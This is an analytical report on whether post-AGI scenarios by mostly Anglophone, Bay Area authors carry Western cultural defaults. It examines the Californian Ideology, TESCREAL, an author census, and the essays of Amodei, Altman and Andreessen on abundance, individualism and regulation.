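# Silicon Valley and Western cultural defaults in visions of the future after AGI

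## What the claim says and who writes the scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A post-AGI scenario is a text that describes how people live, or who runs the world, once such systems exist. Some are forecasts with dates, and others are essays or novels. Much of the best-known work comes from a small, mostly English-speaking group of writers, many of whom live in or near San Francisco. Critics object that these writers present their own society's values as everyone's future.

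Critics repeatedly identify three values in these texts. The first is the independent self, which treats a person as a separate chooser. Cultural psychologists contrast it with the interdependent self, which treats a person as part of relationships and surroundings, and which critics find less often in the texts. The second is consumer abundance, the idea that a good future gives each person more and cheaper goods, services and health. The third is libertarian governance, or rule by markets, private agreement and the freedom to leave, with little state regulation or redistribution.

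A cultural default is a value or institution from the author's own society that a scenario carries forward without argument. If a writer's characters still draw salaries and pay off houses in 2060, and the writer never explains why, those institutions are defaults. Private property is not a default when the writer argues for keeping it, because the writer has then taken a position. Defaults can be good forecasts, since institutions often last a long time.

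Even definitions of AGI can contain a cultural default. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* compares four of them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. The charter's standard is economic, so unpaid care, such as a grandmother's, arguably hardly counts towards it.

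Defaults matter more when institutions act on them. In 2009 the science-policy scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable society reached through technology and backed by institutions. They found that American officials presented nuclear power as a dangerous force that a responsible government would contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. One person's essay becomes part of an imaginary when companies use it to raise money, recruits learn it and ministers repeat it, so a chief executive's blog post can matter far more than an obscure novel with the same content.

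### Where the complaint comes from

The complaint predates today's AI companies. In 1995, *The Californian Ideology*, by the British media scholars Barbrook and Cameron, described a faith that combined San Francisco's bohemian culture with Silicon Valley's entrepreneurial zeal. Its believers were a "virtual class" of engineers, programmers and media workers who were well paid and free to organise their own day, but worked on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of the next job. The hippie left promised them an electronic agora where everyone could speak without fear of censorship, and the free-market right promised an electronic marketplace where each of them could become a successful entrepreneur.

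Barbrook and Cameron gave two reasons why people could hold both of these conflicting visions. First, believers on each side assumed that technology would bring about the society they wanted more or less by itself, so nobody had to choose. Second, both sides disliked the state, the left because it paid for the military and the right because it interfered with markets. Their shared ideal was a "Jeffersonian democracy" of free individuals, which, Barbrook and Cameron pointed out, carried the legacy of slavery. They also described a cultural default in science fiction, before anyone used the phrase for AI. Asimov and Heinlein had filled their futures with space traders and rugged individualists, and the way to the twenty-first century seemed to be a return to the America of the Founding Fathers.

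The essay counters the free-market story with the history of computing. American defence money subsidised successive generations of computers, and the Internet depended almost entirely on the federal government for its first twenty years. These facts can be checked, but the essay's account of what Californians believed relies on *Wired* magazine and popular books, with no count of how many engineers agreed. In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) interviewed Barbrook, who discussed Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* as the essay's inspiration. The interview's title fairly describes the essay's later reception. By 2023, Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, called the phrase "Californian ideology" a buzzword and asked what it meant.

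Some of the people criticised for holding the Californian ideology have since accepted the description. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, extends the criticism to AI companies and quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who told the *New York Times* that the ideology "was real and correct". Others in the industry reject the description. In American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a writer who identifies with the technology world cites a 2017 study by David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra of the political attitudes of technology founders and leaders. Only 24% of them wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. They favoured higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, but they were sceptical of labour unions, and 82% thought it too hard to fire workers.

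Those figures only partly fit the idea of libertarian governance, because this elite wanted less regulation but more redistribution. A reader looking for "libertarian" values in a scenario therefore has reason to check regulation and redistribution separately. However, the study is nearly a decade old, and its respondents ran companies. Few of them wrote about the world after AGI.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more specific accusation, and aimed it at AGI directly. Their acronym TESCREAL joins seven movements:

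- transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds;
- extropianism, an early and libertarian branch of transhumanism that looks forward to limitless expansion;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will bring a rupture in history;
- cosmism, which has posthuman descendants spreading through the universe and re-engineering it;
- rationalism, meaning the community around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and often worry about AI;
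- effective altruism, the attempt to do the most good by evidence and calculation;
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, the thesis is that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Part of the evidence is historical. Julian Huxley, who wrote the founding statement of transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The rest concerns money and membership. Globaia's guide lists the same people under several of the seven headings and traces the money they gave, including more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to an institute founded by the rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and $30 million from the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy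 to OpenAI. Globaia adds that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and that the thesis concerns the people who set the goals and pay for them.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts much of this. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections is the first thing a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan denies that the seven movements form one creed. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

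James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, whom Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025) interviewed about their reply to the thesis, object from the left. They call the bundle a conspiracy theory and say that each philosophy in it has a progressive wing which Gebru and Torres ignore. Another reply, *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, applies the genealogical method to the critics and traces their talk of millenarian AI believers to twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian theology. (Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, still makes the religious comparison, calling the beliefs of technology leaders an eschatology, a doctrine of last things.) If a view's origins discredit it, they seem to discredit both sides here. To learn whether a particular scenario ranks people by intelligence, for example, one has to read it.

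The two accusations also differ in content. Barbrook and Cameron wrote about markets and the state, while the premises Brennan concedes are about minds, machines and space. A writer can accept all of those premises and still want to abolish money.

The anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, asks what such stories do for the people who tell them. She starts from Bronisław Malinowski's fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where myths told how ancestors had come out of the ground at particular spots. The myths justified present claims to land, and Malinowski read them as charters. Schmer-Galunder reads Silicon Valley's stories the same way. A founder who appears in them as a visionary disruptor gains authority, and a story in which AI must either save or kill everyone makes its arrival look inevitable. She judges these stories culturally particular,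 "probably most shaped by mid-twentieth-century Anglophone science fiction", and sets others beside them: Aboriginal songlines, in which ancestral spirits sing the world into being and leave people with duties to specific places, and Afrofuturism, speculative work centred on the African diaspora. (Africanfuturism, a separate term, is speculative work rooted first in Africa.)

Her paper is a conceptual review with no data on who writes scenarios or what they put in them. Her examples are also less Anglophone than her conclusion. Talos is Greek, and Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", in Czech. These examples don't refute the charter idea, because a community can adopt a foreign story and still use it to justify its own authority.

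### Who writes the scenarios

No register of post-AGI scenarios exists, so this report uses twelve texts that people in AI, their critics and journalists often cite. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels follow a galactic society in the care of artificial Minds. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expect people to move their minds into machines, and Robin Hanson works out the economics of a society of copied brains. Yuval Noah Harari fears that algorithms will leave much of humanity without economic use. Max Tegmark sketches a dozen possible worlds, including a libertarian utopia and a benevolent dictatorship, while Nick Bostrom asks what people would do once machines had solved every practical problem. Andreessen, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promise abundance. Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a race to build machines cleverer than people, as does *AI 2027*, which has five authors.

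The biographical details are ones the authors have made public. For *AI 2027* the upbringing is that of one author, the blogger Scott Alexander.

| Text | Author | Raised in | Place of work at the time | Occupation | Gender | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture novels (from 1987) | Banks | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | Novelist | Man | English |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | Moravec | Canada, born in Austria | Pittsburgh | Roboticist | Man | English |
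| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Kurzweil | United States | Massachusetts | Inventor | Man | English |
| *Homo Deus* (2015) | Harari | Israel | Jerusalem | Historian | Man | Hebrew |
| *The Age of Em* (2016) | Hanson | United States | Virginia | Economist | Man | English |
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | Tegmark | Sweden | Massachusetts | Physicist | Man | English |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Andreessen | United States | Silicon Valley | Venture capitalist | Man | English |
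| *Deep Utopia* (2024) | Bostrom | Sweden | Oxford | Philosopher | Man | English |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Aschenbrenner | Germany | San Francisco | Investor, formerly at OpenAI | Man | English |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Amodei | United States | San Francisco | Head of Anthropic | Man | English |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others | United States (Alexander) | Berkeley | Forecasters and a blogger | Men | English |
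| *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Altman | United States | San Francisco | Head of OpenAI | Man | English |

The table is most lopsided in gender and language. It includes no women, and one text in twelve first appeared in a language other than English. Upbringing varies more than the critics suggest. Half of the texts have an author raised outside the United States, although none of the authors whose upbringing is listed grew up in Africa, Latin America, or Asia outside Israel.

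None of the six texts from before 2020 came out of the San Francisco Bay Area, though Moravec and Hanson had both spent earlier years there. Five of the six texts since 2023 did. The label "Silicon Valley" therefore fits the recent scenarios better than the older books their authors grew up reading.

The exceptions help test the critics' explanation. Bostrom and Tegmark come from a country with a large welfare state, and Banks was a Scottish socialist. If upbringing shapes scenarios, theirs should reflect it to some degree. Aschenbrenner is a harder case, because someone who moves overseas to work in San Francisco may already share its values.

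The choice of texts affects all these counts. The texts were chosen because people in AI cite them, which favours authors those people know. If they had been chosen by literary prizes, the list would include Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, a Hugo-winning novella about a world whose robots became self-aware and left the factories, and the authors would not all be men. A list made in Beijing would have entirely different names on it.

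Two communities close to many of the recent authors have surveyed their own members. The 2024 survey of effective altruists received 2,078 responses. Of the respondents, 68.8% were men and 75% were White. The United States was home to 34.4% and the United Kingdom to 13.5%. Only 5.7% lived in the Bay Area, fewer than in London. Roughly 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, a category that roughly matches the Global South (Africa, Latin America and most of Asia and the Pacific, seen as regions with less wealth and less say over technology). On politics, 70% placed themselves on the left and 7.3% called themselves libertarian.

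*2022 Survey Results* reports that 82.7% of LessWrong respondents were White and 51.1% were American, based on fewer than two hundred answers. A larger census of 552 respondents found that 49.6% were American and that the median age was 29. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, the organiser of recent LessWrong censuses estimates from in-person meetups that eight or nine in ten attendees are men. The same comparison gives the White share of the American public as 70.3%, based on a slightly different question. These communities are therefore only somewhat whiter than the American public, but the scenarios are usually about humanity as a whole, and the skew relative to humanity is much larger.

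The surveys are a weak substitute for data on scenario authors. People chose whether to answer, and nobody knows the true make-up of either community. Alexander writes for this readership and Bostrom helped found longtermism. But Banks and Harari belong to neither group, and the head of an AI company has little in common with a student who fills in a survey. The surveys are better evidence about who reads, discusses and corrects the recent scenarios. On politics, they count against the critics, because a community with ten times as many left-leaning members as libertarians is unlikely to have a libertarian consensus.

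### Three claims and their rivals

Critics often make three claims without separating them: that the authors are alike, that the texts share values, and that the first causes the second. A census can support the claim about authors, and the one above does so more for gender and language than for nationality. Only close reading can support the claim about texts. Supporting the causal claim requires a comparison in which only the author changes, for instance by giving writers in many countries the same instructions.

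These claims don't have to be true together. Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both American men who write in English from the Bay Area, but they want opposite things done about AI. Authors from different places can also agree, and four possible explanations other than a shared location are worth checking.

The shared values may come from commercial interest, since people who sell AI gain from a future in which AI supplies plenty and companies like theirs still exist. If so, a Chinese executive should write much as an American one does, and an American novelist should write differently from both. Barbrook and Cameron gave a similar explanation. They thought the ideology appealed to the virtual class because it made sense of life as a contract worker. That explanation is about people's position in the economy and only indirectly about where they grew up.

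A text for officials in Washington will discuss American security, whatever its author privately believes. Comparing what the same author writes for different audiences tests whether that focus comes from the intended readers or from the author's own views.

Genre may explain the pattern. A forecaster starts from existing institutions and extends them, so the method carries the present forward. A novelist needs conflict and characters. Worldbuilding, which describes an imagined world's history, institutions and daily life in consistent detail, makes a writer decide things a ten-page essay can leave out, such as who collects the rubbish. If genre is the explanation, forecasts from Lagos and Berkeley should resemble each other more than a forecast and a novel from the same place.

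The leading AI companies are in a few places, mostly in the United States and China. A forecaster of any nationality who expects AGI soon will set the story there, so American characters and agencies in a scenario are poor evidence of a cultural default. Better evidence is what the characters want and what the author thinks needs no explanation.

These explanations can all be partly true. An essay written for investors by the head of a San Francisco company fits all of them, as well as the critics' explanation, so such essays are a poor test of the causal claim, however influential they are.

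### Four questions to ask of any scenario

Comparing cases as different as a forecast and a novel requires a common set of questions: whose good counts, how people get what they need, who governs, and who is missing or only receives help. The following passage is invented, though its style may resemble that of real essays.

> By 2041 nobody in Harlow County worked unless they wanted to. Each adult had an assistant that knew her tastes and had whatever suited her delivered by noon. Ana no longer had arthritis or a mortgage, and she was thinking of learning to sail. People who disliked a town's rules moved to another town, and the firms that ran the assistants settled any quarrels. Overseas, the assistants had reached the villages, and children there no longer died of malaria.

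Only Ana's good counts in the passage, and it consists of what she happens to like. No one wants anything for a family, a congregation or a river. The author describes an independent self and gives no sign of having considered any other kind.

Private assistants deliver what people need. The passage leaves out who owns the assistants and what they charge. The mortgage is a small detail, but it means that private housing and bank debt still exist after AGI.

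In this scenario, government has shrunk to towns that people can leave and firms that settle disputes, with no votes, courts or taxes. Moving away works as a remedy for someone with savings and no elderly parent living nearby, and the author seems to have had such a person in mind.

The people in "the villages" have no names and no country, and none of them does anything in the story, such as running the clinic or refusing the assistant. The end of malaria would still be a very great good.

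These answers need careful interpretation. If the author had spent a chapter arguing that moving away protects people better than voting, the answer to "who governs" would be the same, but it would be a considered position rather than a default. An omission proves little in a five-sentence passage, which leaves out nearly everything, but it is harder to excuse in an essay of fifteen thousand words. And if the passage came from a brochure for the assistants, commercial interest, rather than the copywriter's cultural background, would explain most of it.

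## Essays by the heads of AI companies

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and until late 2024 he spoke in public mostly about AI's dangers. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the world he hoped for five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that beats Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

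Amodei's essay is a good test of the critics' claim because it is long enough for its omissions to be meaningful, and because he makes a similar complaint about science fiction. He objects that its futures carry "cultural baggage" and unstated assumptions about what is desirable, and that they often read like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture", so a reader can fairly hold his essay to the same standard.

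### Amodei's essay, part by part

Amodei begins by asking, in economic terms, how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and physics similarly limit what intelligence can achieve. His forecast for each field depends on how much these limits restrict progress there.

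Amodei thinks the limits on how much AI can speed up progress are fairly loose in biology. A handful of new tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field, and about one appears each year. The same few researchers tend to discover them, often long after the discovery became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Amodei infers that talent is the bottleneck, so a large supply of AI biologists could make such discoveries ten times as fast, and fifty to a hundred years of medical progress would take five to ten. He doubts that progress could be a hundred times as fast, because some experiments depend on the results of others. He expects an end to most infectious disease and most cancer, and a lifespan of about 150 years.

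Most of the physical-health part of Amodei's essay involves no contested values, since hardly anyone in any culture wants a child to die of malaria. Contested values arise with "biological freedom", his name for full control over one's weight, looks and reproduction. The mental-health part goes further, with new treatments for people who are merely short-tempered or drowsy and an AI coach to help each person become the "best version" of themselves. In the essay, individuals make these choices alone, but in many families parents and grandparents would expect a say in whether a couple screens its embryos. Amodei grants that screening will be controversial, but he considers only whether the public would support it. He mentions older people mainly as a cost to Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes, which he expects better health to rescue.

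He is less confident about poor countries. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer but did little for poor ones. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20% a year, half from new technology and half from better decisions by "AI finance ministers and central bankers". He cites the precedent of East Asia, where government planners achieved about 10% a year by promoting exports.

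An economy growing 20% a year becomes two and a half times as large in five years and about six times as large in ten. Amodei puts income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 per person, so at that rate the region would take about ten years to reach China's present level of roughly $13,000, and longer if its population kept growing. He also writes that much of the rest of the developing world would surpass the current US level of $75,000. Mexico would do so within ten years, but India would still be far below it.

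The actors in this part of Amodei's essay are AI companies, policymakers in rich countries and philanthropists. Governments in poor countries appear as possibly corrupt, or as customers who may hesitate, although he wants to respect their self-determination. Amodei worries about people who decline the new technologies, compares them to the anti-vaccine movement, and fears that they will be those "least able to make good decisions". He rules out forcing them and suggests teaching them more science. He never discusses a good reason to refuse, though a finance ministry, for example, might well object to taking advice from a system that a foreign company owns.

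Dario Amodei is more pessimistic about democracy than his critics usually report. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour it, since AI also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures the supply of chips, keeps them from its adversaries, builds military superiority and shares AI's benefits with countries that support it. If this works, he thinks the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

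Amodei argues for democracy at length, so his support for it is a considered position rather than a cultural default. His use of 1991 as a symbol of triumph is closer to a default, because the year has that meaning mainly for people in the West and in the countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. In 1991 Somalia's state collapsed, India pledged its gold to avoid bankruptcy, and Russians were about to see their incomes and life expectancy fall.

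The entente also conflicts with the part on health, where Amodei treats access to cures as something rich countries owe to everyone. Under the entente, that access is a "carrot" for governments that stop competing with the democracies. He doesn't explain what happens to a malaria patient whose government refuses.

Inside democracies, he wants the state to do more. AI would help make judges' decisions more consistent, monitor for rights violations, and help citizens claim every benefit the law entitles them to.

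The last part, on work and meaning, contains the essay's clearest statement of an interdependent view of people: meaning comes "mostly from human relationships and connection". His own examples are video games, swimming, walking, talking to friends and cycling up a mountain. None involves looking after a parent, and religious practice comes up only in a remark about hunter-gatherers. He does not take capitalism for granted. He expects today's economic arrangements to stop making sense eventually, and he lists possible replacements without choosing one, including a universal basic income, an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, and Whuffie, a currency of reputation from a Cory Doctorow novel.

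Near the end he concedes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". But he also finds it "overdetermined", as if most attempts to imagine a good world would end up in roughly the same place. He argues that nearly everyone has intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy, and that following them through leads to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. The argument is weak in its choice of intuitions. Duty to one's parents is at least as widespread as a taste for autonomy, and a society that started from it might end up with different institutions. His claim could be tested by checking whether people elsewhere who imagine good futures imagine similar ones.

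### Altman's optimism and Andreessen's markets

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words, on 23 September 2024. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported that he foresaw "massive prosperity" and a future too bright for anyone to do it justice in writing now, so he described little of it. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* summarised his one specific warning, that if AI stays scarce, people may fight wars over it and it may become a tool for the rich. His remedy is cheaper and more plentiful computing power, which OpenAI also needs for itself.

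Altman (2025) gave more detail the following June in "The Gentle Singularity", which nearly 600,000 people have read, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). He writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families and "swim in lakes". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks people will find new things to want and new work to do, and that a richer world will be able to afford policies it could not consider before. He expects a new social contract to develop gradually but doesn't describe its terms.

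In Altman's vision of the future, the people who do well resemble start-up founders. "Three Observations", his post from February 2025, predicts that "agency, willfulness, and determination" will become extremely valuable. In June he wrote that he expected success for the "idea guys", whom engineers used to mock for having a plan but no team. He also worries that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and is open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI to use. Unlike a basic income, this would give the poor his industry's product instead of money.

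Altman imagines a subsistence farmer "from a thousand years ago" to show how odd modern work would look to an outsider. He could have chosen a farmer living today, since hundreds of millions of people still farm mainly to feed their own households.

Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, argues for much that Altman leaves vague. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he bases his case against central planning on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central office can collect it. He uses David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to argue that a free market will provide high employment at any level of technology. According to this theory, even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

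Ricardo's theory shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a wage they can live on. Amodei accepts the argument for the near future but expects it to fail once AI becomes cheap and capable enough. He and Andreessen therefore disagree about basic income, which Amodei thinks may be a small part of the answer and Andreessen thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

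Andreessen calls his techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's list of enemies supports Meyer's view that the manifesto is political. It includes socialism, "tech ethics" and the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty and health that United Nations members adopted in 2015.

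The cultural defaults in Andreessen's manifesto are in its examples, since he defends markets and individualism openly. He opens with a quotation that presents the Bushmen of the Kalahari and the Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands as living examples of how humans used to subsist. To show that abundance makes people equal, he quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. His 56 "patron saints" are mostly American or European, though they include the Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma and the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo. Also on the list are John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel, and Louis Rossetto, a founder of *Wired*, the magazine on which Barbrook and Cameron based much of their account of the Californian Ideology.

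| Question | Amodei | Altman | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts? | Everyone's, as health and choice: "empowered to choose what they want to become" | The individual with plans: "more impact than ever before" | The producer and the buyer: "agency", "individualism" |
| How do people get what they need? | Markets, aid and public programmes, later "some new and stranger thing" | Cheap AI and new jobs: "we'll all get better stuff" | Wages and falling prices: "Let's stick with money" |
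| Who governs? | Democracies, which "set the terms" for AI | Users, within "broad bounds society has to decide on" | Markets, protected by a "technologically strong America" |
| Who is missing or only receives help? | Poor countries, which "won't fully catch up" at first | Poor people, who at most receive AI to use | Foragers, who illustrate the past |

### Barkett's comparison

The most detailed academic reading of these essays, Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), supports part of the critics' case. Barkett compared "The Intelligence Age" with *Machines of Loving Grace* and found four rhetorical moves in both. The paper treats both essays as attempts to establish a sociotechnical imaginary of the kind Jasanoff and Kim described in governments.

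The first is "self-exemption", in which the author criticises others for talking like prophets, then does the same. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most disease. The second is "teleological naturalization", in which the author presents AI as the next stage of history, so that nobody seems to have decided to build it. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and writes that humanity has "figured out how to melt sand" and get intelligence from it. This description leaves out the particular companies that raised money to do so.

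"Qualified acknowledgment" means conceding a risk without changing the forecast. Altman admits that jobs will disappear, then points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Barkett calls the last move "implicit indispensability". Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, but both describe a future that nobody can reach without companies like theirs.

The third move fits Altman much better than Amodei. Barkett argues that Amodei's concessions do not affect his essay's argument, but several change its conclusions. Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because experiments must be run in order, and he proposes the entente because he is unsure whether AI favours democracy. Barkett also reads "eternal 1991" as a promise of permanent victory, but Amodei writes that this is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett's claim that the state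 appears in the essay mainly as a military instrument overlooks the passages on courts, benefits and universal access to treatment.

Barkett's finding about poor countries holds up better. Their people are the most prominent beneficiaries in both essays but have no part in deciding what AI should be for. Amodei's essay supports this finding. He thanks seven named people for reviewing his drafts, most of them American or British academics and writers, and he cites no economist or health official from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The closest he comes to an exception is Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei would like every dissident to have an AI version of Popović.

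Barkett concludes that the moves come from the position the two companies share. The companies compete, and their leaders differ in temperament and attitude to risk, so one would expect the essays to differ more if they were only marketing. Barkett concedes that imitation or common market pressures may explain part of the likeness, and that no comparable company offers a counterexample. The paper also has no evidence about how readers responded.

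Two documents cannot separate position from culture, however, because Altman and Amodei have the same job in the same city.

### Are they libertarians?

David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies, and published the results in a journal in 2019. The founders wanted less regulation but more redistribution, which already counts against the label. Other wealthy Americans seldom hold this combination of views, and the researchers attributed it partly to values that founders share. Self-interest is a poor explanation for the founders' support for redistribution, since they would have paid the taxes.

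The survey predates ChatGPT, and its respondents answered questions about ordinary business regulation. On AI regulation, the heads of the leading companies have since moved a long way from the founders' distrust of regulators. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating advanced AI models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would fund income support, possibly a universal basic income. The money would come from taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, and his own industry's shareholders would pay much of either tax.

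Elsewhere in the same essay, Amodei still shows the older distrust of regulators. For drugs and other products that AI helps to invent, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss a danger. In 2024 he similarly argued that they should have approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine.

Five months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training as well as release, and a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day delay of this kind. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative *National Review*,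 described a cool response outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting tests that small rivals can't afford. Sacks's charge has some merit, because a company that helps to write the rules knows in advance how to comply. But the June proposal exempted models below the computing threshold, which would spare most small developers, and a delay between generations of models hurts the leading company most. Sacks's charge also differs from that of Silicon Valley's critics, because he accuses Amodei of wanting too much government.

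Altman has made a similar request in vaguer terms. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan he wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. OpenAI's *Our principles* adds that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone shares in the gains. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found Congress and the White House in no hurry to respond to the industry's warnings. By contrast, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that does call itself libertarian, expressed hope that the prospect of a presidential veto would keep any new AI law "light-touch".

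### Commercial position or culture

Critics allege three values in these texts: consumer abundance, the independent self and libertarian governance. The first two appear in all of them. Amodei's version of abundance consists mostly of health, and Altman's mostly of "stuff". Andreessen argues for the independent self, while Amodei and Altman mostly assume it, Amodei even where he praises relationships. Only Andreessen fits the libertarian label, and not perfectly, since he wants a strong American military and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. The label is wrong for Amodei and at best half right for Altman.

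The writers' commercial interests explain their promises of abundance well. An AI company needs investors to believe that its product will make the world rich, and "The Intelligence Age" appeared while OpenAI was reportedly raising more than $6 billion, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* noted at the time. Even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. Commercial interests may also explain the split over regulation. Andreessen's firm backs many young companies that would have to meet new rules, while Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to comply. All three men work in the same place, so local culture can't explain that disagreement.

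Barkett thinks commercial interest is an incomplete explanation, because an essay about civilisation also helps to create its author's role as a steward of humanity's future. A more practical difficulty is that commercial interest can explain almost anything. It can explain an executive's opposition to regulation as protecting profits, and his support for it as shutting out rivals. Only proposals that cost executives' own companies money would count against the explanation. Amodei's taxes would do so, but proposing a tax costs a company much less than paying one. The 14-day delay is better evidence because Anthropic bears the cost now.

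Culture explains the details better, because most of them, such as 1991, Medicare and a bicycle ride up a mountain, do little to help a company sell AI. In a more recent example, Altman and Pachocki want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", and they illustrate this by asking readers to imagine electricity reaching "a rural American town in the 1920s". They could have chosen a present-day example from outside America, since hundreds of millions of people, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, still have no electricity. They also leave out that private utilities had passed over most American farms, which got power only after 1935, when the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives.

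## AI 2027, a forecast written in Berkeley

Commercial interest explains less about *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI and called for more openness from AI companies when he left. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. These four wrote the content, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it livelier. The team has a tie to the industry, though, through Jonas Vollmer, who runs its operations and also works for a venture fund that invested early in Anthropic, according to Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*.

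Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present day and asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI does much of the research from 2027 onward. They warn that progress could be about five times slower or faster than they depict.

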